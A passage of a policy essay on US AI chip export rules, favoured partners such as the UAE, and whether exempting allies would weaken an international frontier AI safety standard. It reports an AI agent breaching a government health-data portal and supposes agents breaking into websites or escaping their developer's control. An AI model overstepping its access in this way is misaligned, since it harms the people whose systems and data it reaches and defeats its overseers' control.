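Leading states rarely say officially that favouring some partners offends the others. The statement is weak evidence, though, because a new administration was explaining why it had scrapped its predecessor's policy, and chip companies wanted the sales. The European objections were also mostly about which group a country was in, and a government can ask to join the favoured group without rejecting the practice of having one.

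### Chips for the Gulf

Two days after the announcement, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two companies, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It made the approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements.

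The UAE then received much broader favourable treatment. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out a rule that moved it into group A:5 on 10 July 2026 and removed it from the lists of countries of concern for missiles and for chemical and biological weapons. The table of favoured countries also shows participation in the four main export-control regimes, including the MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the UAE takes part in none of them. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* observes that American rules had until then treated the UAE, a close security partner, like a serious diversion risk on paper.

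BIS cited the UAE's key role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and its investment of more than a trillion dollars in the United States. The only reasons BIS gave that concern safety were the UAE's own system of export controls and the American control officer stationed there.

The new status does not let everyone in the UAE buy chips freely. National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects press reports to that effect, pointing out that BIS must approve each recipient by name. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists those approved so far:

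- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, for 270 days
- eight American companies, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with their subsidiaries

Other companies can ask BIS for approval. BIS will decide each case on national security and foreign policy grounds, including the applicant's compliance record. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls this process "newly-established, but undefined". BIS keeps its separate powers to stop exports to dangerous users or for dangerous purposes, even when the buyer is on the approved list.

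G42 and Core42 can keep their approval after 6 April 2027 by becoming American companies. Otherwise, they have to apply like anyone else. Moving a company's legal home to the United States might make the company easier for American courts to reach, but it does not by itself make a data centre harder to steal from. According to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*, the approvals were also subject to a commercial condition, the UAE's reaffirmed promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

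### The export programme and Pax Silica

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to promote American AI abroad. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, models and applications for particular countries, and the government helps with finance and diplomacy. Each package must include measures to secure the models and comply with export controls, but the order's main aims are to sell American technology and to make other countries less dependent on adversaries' technology.

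On 12 December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of partners that promise to cooperate on AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the UAE and India joined early in 2026. India, which had been in the middle group under the AI Diffusion Rule, responded by moving closer to Washington, as it had after its nuclear waiver.

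The declaration is not binding and exempts no one from chip licence requirements. Within a year of signing it, Singapore faced a new licence requirement and Israel faced new restrictions on its chip designers. Those two cases should worry any government that joined in the hope of protection from American controls.

### Sales to China

The United States has also loosened its chip export rules for China, the country it most wanted to restrict. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of certain chips to China and Macau. The change covers Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, but not Nvidia's newest models.

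The conditions in the Federal Register serve different purposes. Buyers must screen their customers to stop unauthorised remote use, which is a safety condition. An independent American laboratory must test the chips to check that they are no more powerful than the seller claims. To protect American buyers, exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount sold for use in the United States or take factory capacity away from American orders. In December 2025 Trump had also said that the government would take 25 percent of the proceeds.

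Under the AI Diffusion Rule, Poland could have bought about 50,000 chips over three years without special arrangements. A year later, China's ceiling had no fixed number and rose with American sales, so it could be many times higher. A Polish official could reasonably ask what danger the cap on Poland had been meant to prevent, although BIS can still refuse any Chinese application and the H200 was already behind the best chips.

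### The rule of November 2026

BIS published a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, the former head of Nvidia. Huang had resigned days earlier amid a scandal about an alleged Chinese spy linked to the Nvidia customer Megaspeed, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, which relies on TechCrunch.

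Chinese companies that could not import chips had been renting them in other countries' data centres. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 750 H100 chips, to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among connected sites, and a supplier that cannot get information about a data centre's customers must assume that the data centre will exceed the limit.

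This part of the rule applies regardless of alliances, and Katten warns in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that it covers data centres in allied countries too. The one exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, which BIS considers less dangerous. Of all the American rules since January 2025, this one comes closest to judging how the chips are used and ignoring how friendly the host country is.

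The rule's other main part does treat countries differently. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries that already needed licences for advanced chips. BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in all five if the shipments are reported. Reporting is a real check, but a Singaporean company with equally good security cannot use the exemption.

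The treatment of Israel is more surprising. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), chip designers headquartered in Israel cannot get the "authorized" status open to companies in Taiwan and two favoured country groups, and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. The United States tolerates Israel's nuclear arsenal but evidently does not extend the same leniency to chips. BIS may simply have excluded Israel by accident when it drew up the groups.

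Holland & Knight also notes that the rule removed the control on model weights, which BIS had never enforced. American export rules therefore now control the destination of chips much more closely than that of the most powerful models' weights. If BIS had mainly wanted to prevent the theft of dangerous models, it would probably have kept the weights control or replaced it.

| Decision | Who benefited | Security conditions | Other grounds |
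|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | 18 named partners | Mostly for extra chips in the middle group | Alliance; keeping computing power in partner countries |
| Gulf licences, November 2025 | G42 and Humain | Security and reporting requirements | Investment and partnership |
| China, January 2026 | Chinese buyers of H200 chips | Customer screening and testing | American supply first; a share of the proceeds |
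| UAE, July 2026 | Government, two local companies, eight American ones | Approval by name; checks on end use | Military help; matching investment |
| Five countries, November 2026 | Companies with American headquarters | Reports on shipments | The company's nationality |

No decision in the table rested solely on alignment with the United States, but a buyer with better connections in Washington could have got around any of them fairly easily. The security conditions mostly govern who receives the chips and who uses them. They do not require buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities, as a safety standard for frontier AI presumably would.

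### Laws that leave out the military

Europe's AI rules contain few exemptions for partners but large ones for the governments that wrote them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them, so a system that both the army and civilian customers use still has to comply. The exclusion is based on the EU treaties, which leave national security to each member state.

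One clause of the EU AI Act favours partners by exempting foreign public authorities that use AI in police or judicial cooperation with the EU, if their country provides adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. Any country that meets this condition can benefit, at least in principle, so the clause is a better example of a criteria-based exemption than anything in the American chip rules.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, commits its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. It does not cover national defence. Parties also do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law. Governments outside Europe can join, and the United States signed it under Biden.

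Like the NPT's privilege for the five nuclear-weapon states, these exclusions are stated in the text from the start, but they apply equally to every party. A government that joins the convention knows that the other parties' militaries are also excluded, so nobody can complain later of a broken bargain. But the rules do not cover some of the most dangerous uses of AI, and a state can exempt more of its work by describing it as national security.

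The United States has no comparable law to exempt itself from. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on what the administration calls super intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. That would make it awkward for the US government to demand binding duties of foreign developers, whether or not it exempted its allies.

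### How other states have responded

Most governments left out of the favoured groups have asked for better terms instead of abandoning any commitment. Poland and other EU members wanted to be treated like France. The UAE offered investment, received most of what it wanted, and in July entered the group that once seemed reserved for treaty allies and members of the export-control regimes. This fits Polansky's view that such complaints come mostly from envy.

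Malaysia tightened its own controls. It began requiring permits in July 2025 for anyone re-exporting American AI chips, and in November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The threat of American restrictions probably explains much of this. BIS warned in the November rule that it might punish countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a worse place in its country groups. Enforcement through fear of punishment seems to be working in Malaysia's case, despite the generous terms given to the UAE.

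China condemned the AI Diffusion Rule and has used American favouritism in its diplomacy. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. But China did not readily accept better terms when it got them. Its regulators summoned Nvidia that July over alleged back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market, and its customs officers reportedly held up H200 chips in January 2026. China's aim of replacing American suppliers with its own chip industry explains its conduct better than any grievance about unequal treatment.

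These cases provide very little evidence about whether exemptions damage safety norms. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so no country reached its cap. By early December 2026, the UAE's new status was five months old and the November rule was barely two weeks old, with public comments open until 19 January. Governments also badly want American chips, so they have a reason not to voice any resentment. They may speak more freely once Chinese chips are good enough to replace American ones.

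The next informative date is 6 April 2027, when the approval of G42 and Core42 expires. BIS could then publish what it found about their security, or let them stay on the list because they have become American companies. Other buyers would learn from its choice whether better security is worth paying for.

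## What exemptions would do to a common standard for frontier AI

American chip rules affect who can buy computing power, but no worldwide agreement requires developers to test a frontier model before releasing it or to stop training one that looks dangerous. Researchers have drafted such agreements, and the United States and China have started talking about the risks. Nobody can yet observe how exempting allies would affect a common standard, so the argument must rest on how the drafts would work and on comparisons with older weapons.

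### Allies in two proposals

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt to progress towards AI that is smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that such a system, built with anything like current methods, could wipe out humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing council. The agreement would set compute thresholds in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The thresholds they give as examples are:

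- above 10²⁴ FLOP, a ban on training;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, training only with approval and monitoring;
- below 10²² FLOP, no restriction.

These limits are strict. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, which is 20 times the level where the ban would begin.

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt "must extend to all countries" to be effective. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A capable AI company in an exempted allied state could be that developer, and the halt would then protect everyone for only about that long.

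The coalition would also use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against outsiders that kept developing dangerous AI, and might even disrupt their work. An exempted ally would be doing what other countries were sanctioned for doing, much as the United States may one day allow Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium while forbidding Iran to do so.

The proposal exempts some activities, such as developing self-driving cars, but any member could use these exemptions whatever its alliances. It also favours its two sponsors, the United States and China, which would govern the agreement and whose own verification efforts would carry special weight. But both would have to stop when everyone else did, whereas the NPT let its five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons while they negotiated.

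Belfield would instead enforce safety rules through the supply of chips. Each government would regulate large training runs, requiring risk assessments beforehand and independent tests before release. An international agency modelled on the IAEA would certify these national rules, and a country without certification could not import advanced chips. On paper, a country's access to chips would depend on its rules, whether it was an American ally or a rival. The agency might be less neutral in practice, because Belfield expects it to grow out of cooperation among allies, through a network of government AI safety institutes that did not include China when he wrote.

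An import ban also puts little pressure on a country that makes its own chips. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while they tried to build a domestic alternative, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He thought the companies were many years behind. The threat of a ban would put more pressure on American allies that depend on imports, so Washington would lose leverage by exempting them.

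Belfield also suggests a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together in secure facilities. Agreements with adversaries come in the last of its five phases. The project would not exempt its members from the standard if the international agency inspected it as strictly as it inspected everyone else. If the members certified their own work, they would have a larger exemption than any in the nuclear record, since even the NPT's five nuclear powers promised not to pass their weapons to anyone.

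### The US–China talks

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), has the same content but uses the term "artificial intelligence" instead of "super intelligence".

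In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This was the closest the talks came to a common standard, but exchanging practices commits neither government to follow them. Two weeks later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, argued that the next topic worth discussing was what developers must do before they release a system.

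UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next session would take place on 27 November, through the same trade negotiators' channel. Neither government appears to have published an account of it by 4 December. The two governments also don't seem to have publicly raised the treatment of each other's allies, which is unsurprising because there is no standard to exempt them from. UDN's *美政府示警大陸投資風險 陸商務部批：惡意干涉中國內政* reported that China accused Washington of double standards on 1 December, but over trade and investment measures. These included the American rule on renting chips overseas, which China said interfered with its normal cooperation with other countries.

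Allies could become an issue sooner through the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents and then agree on when to notify each other. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent, a system that acts on its own, breaking into websites in either country. But the channel connects only Washington and Beijing. If an agent built by a French company shut down a Chinese hospital, the United States might not know about it, and France would not have promised to warn anyone.

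### Misuse, accidents and who holds the system

The strongest argument for exempting allies is that some dangers of a powerful AI system depend greatly on who has it. A government might use such a system for cyberattacks or to gain a military advantage, but the United States has less to fear if Britain has it than if North Korea does. An ally might even use the extra capability to help defend its partner.

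The argument is less convincing to China. If the United States and China agreed to limit military AI and Washington then exempted Britain, Chinese officials would see an unrestricted model on the American side. They could respond by exempting a partner of their own. Bessent says Trump and Xi reached an understanding in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions, and the same problem could affect it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement includes this understanding. If an ally's autonomous weapons operated alongside American forces, China would want to know whether the understanding covered them. The two governments have not explained how they would monitor each other, let alone allies.

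An ally may also fail to keep the system to itself. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs from stealing its models. Companies may have improved since. But an exemption based on trust in the ally requires, at a minimum, security good enough to keep anyone else from getting the system.

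Accidents are different because a developer might lose the ability to direct or stop its own system, and the damage could reach any country. According to VOA's article on the incident channel, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for health data. OpenAI is based in the United States, Australia's main ally, but the alliance did not prevent the breach.

An example with invented numbers shows what this does to the case for an exemption. Suppose that five states have companies developing frontier AI, and that a disaster in any of them would harm all five. Under a common standard each state has a 0.5 percent chance of causing such a disaster in a given year. Without the standard it has a 3 percent chance. If the states' accidents are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 minus the chance that all five avoid one:

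- All comply: 1 − 0.995⁵ = 2.5 percent
- One exempt: 1 − 0.995⁴ × 0.97 = 4.9 percent
- Two exempt: 1 − 0.995³ × 0.97² = 7.3 percent
- No standard: 1 − 0.97⁵ = 14.1 percent

One exemption raises the chance of a disaster over ten years from 22 percent to 40 percent, and the state that granted it faces that risk along with everyone else. The result is the same whether the exempted state is an ally or an enemy, because the calculation does not depend on any state's intentions.

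The exemption would do much less harm if the ally were unusually careful, as a sponsor might claim it is. If the ally's risk without the standard were only 1 percent, the joint risk would rise to 3.0 percent. But a developer that careful is presumably already doing most of what the standard requires, so it should not find compliance very difficult.

These figures also assume that the developers' risks are independent. If several developers used the same flawed method, their disasters would tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one would be lower. Competition could raise that chance. If fear of being overtaken by the exempted state led the four complying states to cut corners, doubling each one's risk to 1 percent, the joint risk would reach 6.8 percent.

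The same arithmetic supports part of Belfield's idea. If three of the five states merged their development into one project that met the standard, only three projects would remain and the joint risk would fall to 1.5 percent. If the merged project were exempt, and so had a 3 percent risk, the joint risk would be 4.0 percent, which is higher than with five separate developers that all comply. An allied project can therefore reduce the risk, but only if its members hold it to the standard.

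### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Most of the evidence about allied exemptions comes from nuclear weapons, which resemble frontier AI in some respects, such as needing scarce and expensive equipment. Belfield finds the AI supply chain even more concentrated. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas only one to three companies perform many of the steps in making AI chips. A few governments could therefore enforce a standard. Each could also ask for a favour in return, because the standard would not work without its cooperation.

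Far fewer states matter in AI. Nearly all of the NPT's members had little wish for a bomb, so the treaty could allow a few exceptions and still bind most of the world. Exempting one of five AI developers leaves a fifth of the dangerous activity outside the rules and gives the others less reason to keep complying. In the ten-state model of enforcement, each remaining state could still see eight of its nine counterparts complying after one exemption, but with five states it would see only three of four.

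The leading state would also be in a different position than it was under the NPT, which let the United States keep the weapons it already had. A halt to frontier AI would stop it from building something it does not yet have and expects to build first. Trump has said that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The United States might therefore exempt itself before it considered exempting its allies, and an ally could reasonably ask why it should accept limits that Washington would not.

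A private AI company could avoid the standard by training its next model in an exempted country, either by building there or by renting computers there over the internet. This problem has no close nuclear equivalent, because a power company cannot move a country's weapons programme abroad. An exemption might attract a frontier developer to a country that has none today. Scher and colleagues think that perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and some of them could move as well. To prevent this, an exemption would have to cover only named companies or projects.

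Six large American companies have made commitments to the White House under the September 2026 accord. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reports that they agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to set minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. These commitments could become part of a wider standard because they apply to the companies themselves. But they are voluntary, and nobody has said whether they would cover a model that one of the companies trained with a foreign partner.

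Thresholds are also less stable in AI. Uranium enriched to 90 percent is as dangerous today as it was in 1968, but AI developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. Suppose, again with an invented rate, that training methods become three times as efficient each year. After two years, an ally allowed to train with up to 10²⁵ FLOP could build a model that would originally have needed nine times as much. Its exemption would allow more capable models even though the text had not changed. Partly for this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better training methods. Belfield, who wants to regulate only the few largest models, expects the threshold to rise over time. An exemption that seems modest under that approach could be far too generous if the threshold stayed fixed.

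The comparison with nuclear safeguards is weakest on verification. The IAEA has decades of experience and a fairly clear idea of how much material makes a bomb, while no international body inspects AI developers. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access to chips at first, and banning anyone from keeping more than about 16 H100 chips, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. An exemption would weaken this system even in countries under inspection, because if chips went missing there, inspectors could not tell whether someone had smuggled them to the exempted country. The nuclear record probably makes allied exemptions look safer than they would be for AI, although AI has the advantage of more concentrated suppliers.

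### Possible terms for an exemption

Negotiators could refuse all exemptions, publish criteria for granting them, set a time limit on them, or ask for inspections in return. The five-state example gives a rough idea of how each option would affect the risk of accidents, assuming the other states do not change their behaviour.

| Terms | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No exemptions | 2.5% | 22% |
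| One state exempt for two years | 4.9%, then 2.5% | 26% |
| One state exempt, with inspections that cut its risk to 1% | 3.0% | 26% |
| Any state exempt if its risk is at most 1%, and all five use this | 4.9% | 39% |
| One state exempt without conditions | 4.9% | 40% |

A standard without exemptions is the safest if every state accepts it. It can still allow safe activities, as MIRI's proposal does, because a carve-out for self-driving cars applies no matter who builds them. It is also the easiest to check, since inspectors do not have to work out which projects the rules cover. Its weakness is that a government with an urgent reason to depart from the standard can only break it or withdraw.

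Published criteria look fairer than a favour to a named state, but the table shows that if they let every state run a 1 percent risk and all five do, the joint risk is about as high as if one state were exempt without conditions. The nuclear suppliers could worry less about this because only India, Pakistan and Israel were likely to apply. For AI accidents, safe criteria would have to be nearly as strict as the standard itself. They could let a state meet the standard by a different method, such as another way of testing a model, if the result was equally safe.

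A time limit on an exemption helps if a state needs time to build up its inspectors or bring an unfinished project into compliance. But even two years, a short time for a treaty, is long enough to train several generations of AI models. Sponsors may also extend an exemption for reasons unrelated to safety, as American presidents did for Pakistan while they needed its help in Afghanistan. Extensions should therefore require the other members' consent, and the exemption should end if they do not agree.

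Compensating inspection would let an ally exempt a project from some rules in return for closer monitoring. Washington accepted a version of this from Saudi Arabia in place of the Additional Protocol, although the bilateral terms apply only at listed sites. China would not be reassured about an American ally if all the inspectors came from the United States or friendly governments. A British minister might find it easier to accept the standard than to admit Chinese inspectors to a British data centre. Closer monitoring also has to lower the risk, and an inspector who can watch a dangerous training run but not stop it does not make it safer.

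Governments could avoid some requests for exemptions by writing a standard that restricts training only after tests find a specified dangerous ability. Allies would not need exemptions before then. But they would have the strongest reason to ask for one just after a test found such an ability, when an exemption would do the most harm. The standard's sponsors would have to agree in advance that no government could request one at that point.

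The conditions for ending a standard could also reduce the pressure for exemptions. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt once researchers have a multi-year record of solving the relevant safety problems and broadly agree that their methods work. If the halt ends for all countries together, an ally has a reason to wait. But if the sponsors decide that they or their allies are ready before everyone else, they will in effect have created an exemption.

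### A pact that nobody would sign without favours

Defenders of exemptions can argue that all this assumes governments will agree to a standard. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between Washington and Beijing allow. If governments will sign only a pact that includes exemptions, refusing to grant exemptions would leave no pact to protect anyone.

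The five-state example shows when this argument succeeds. Suppose the sponsors are certain to get a pact if they exempt one ally, which means a yearly risk of 4.9 percent. If they refuse, either all five states sign and the risk is 2.5 percent, or the talks collapse and it is 14.1 percent. Refusing is better only if the chance that all five sign is above 79 percent, and few negotiators could be that confident. But if China also insists on exempting a partner, the risk under the pact rises to 7.3 percent, and refusing is better if the chance that all five sign is above 58 percent. Refusing exemptions therefore makes more sense when a deal needs more of them.

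This comparison favors exemptions because it assumes that an ally's refusal to join would make the talks fail. If the other four states would go ahead anyway, the risk is 4.9 percent whether the ally stays out or joins with an exemption. The exemption then achieves nothing unless the ally gives something in return, such as access for inspectors or a promise to report accidents. Sponsors that refuse an exemption now can still offer one later.

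The government most able to wreck an AI pact would be one of its sponsors. The landmine treaty spread without the United States, but an AI standard without the United States or China would leave out much of the danger it was meant to address. Most American allies have smaller AI industries and depend on imported chips, so they would find it hard to stay out of a pact that both Washington and Beijing enforced. South Korea was in a similar position in 1975, when it ratified the NPT under American pressure.

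Sponsors can also win over a reluctant ally without exempting it from the rules. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. In Verdier's model of the NPT, the nuclear powers likewise offer some countries security guarantees to get them to join. The sponsor has to spend money or give up some freedom of action to provide these favours, but they do not raise the chance of an accident. They will be less useful with an ally that mainly wants its own frontier developer, because the standard exists to limit such developers.
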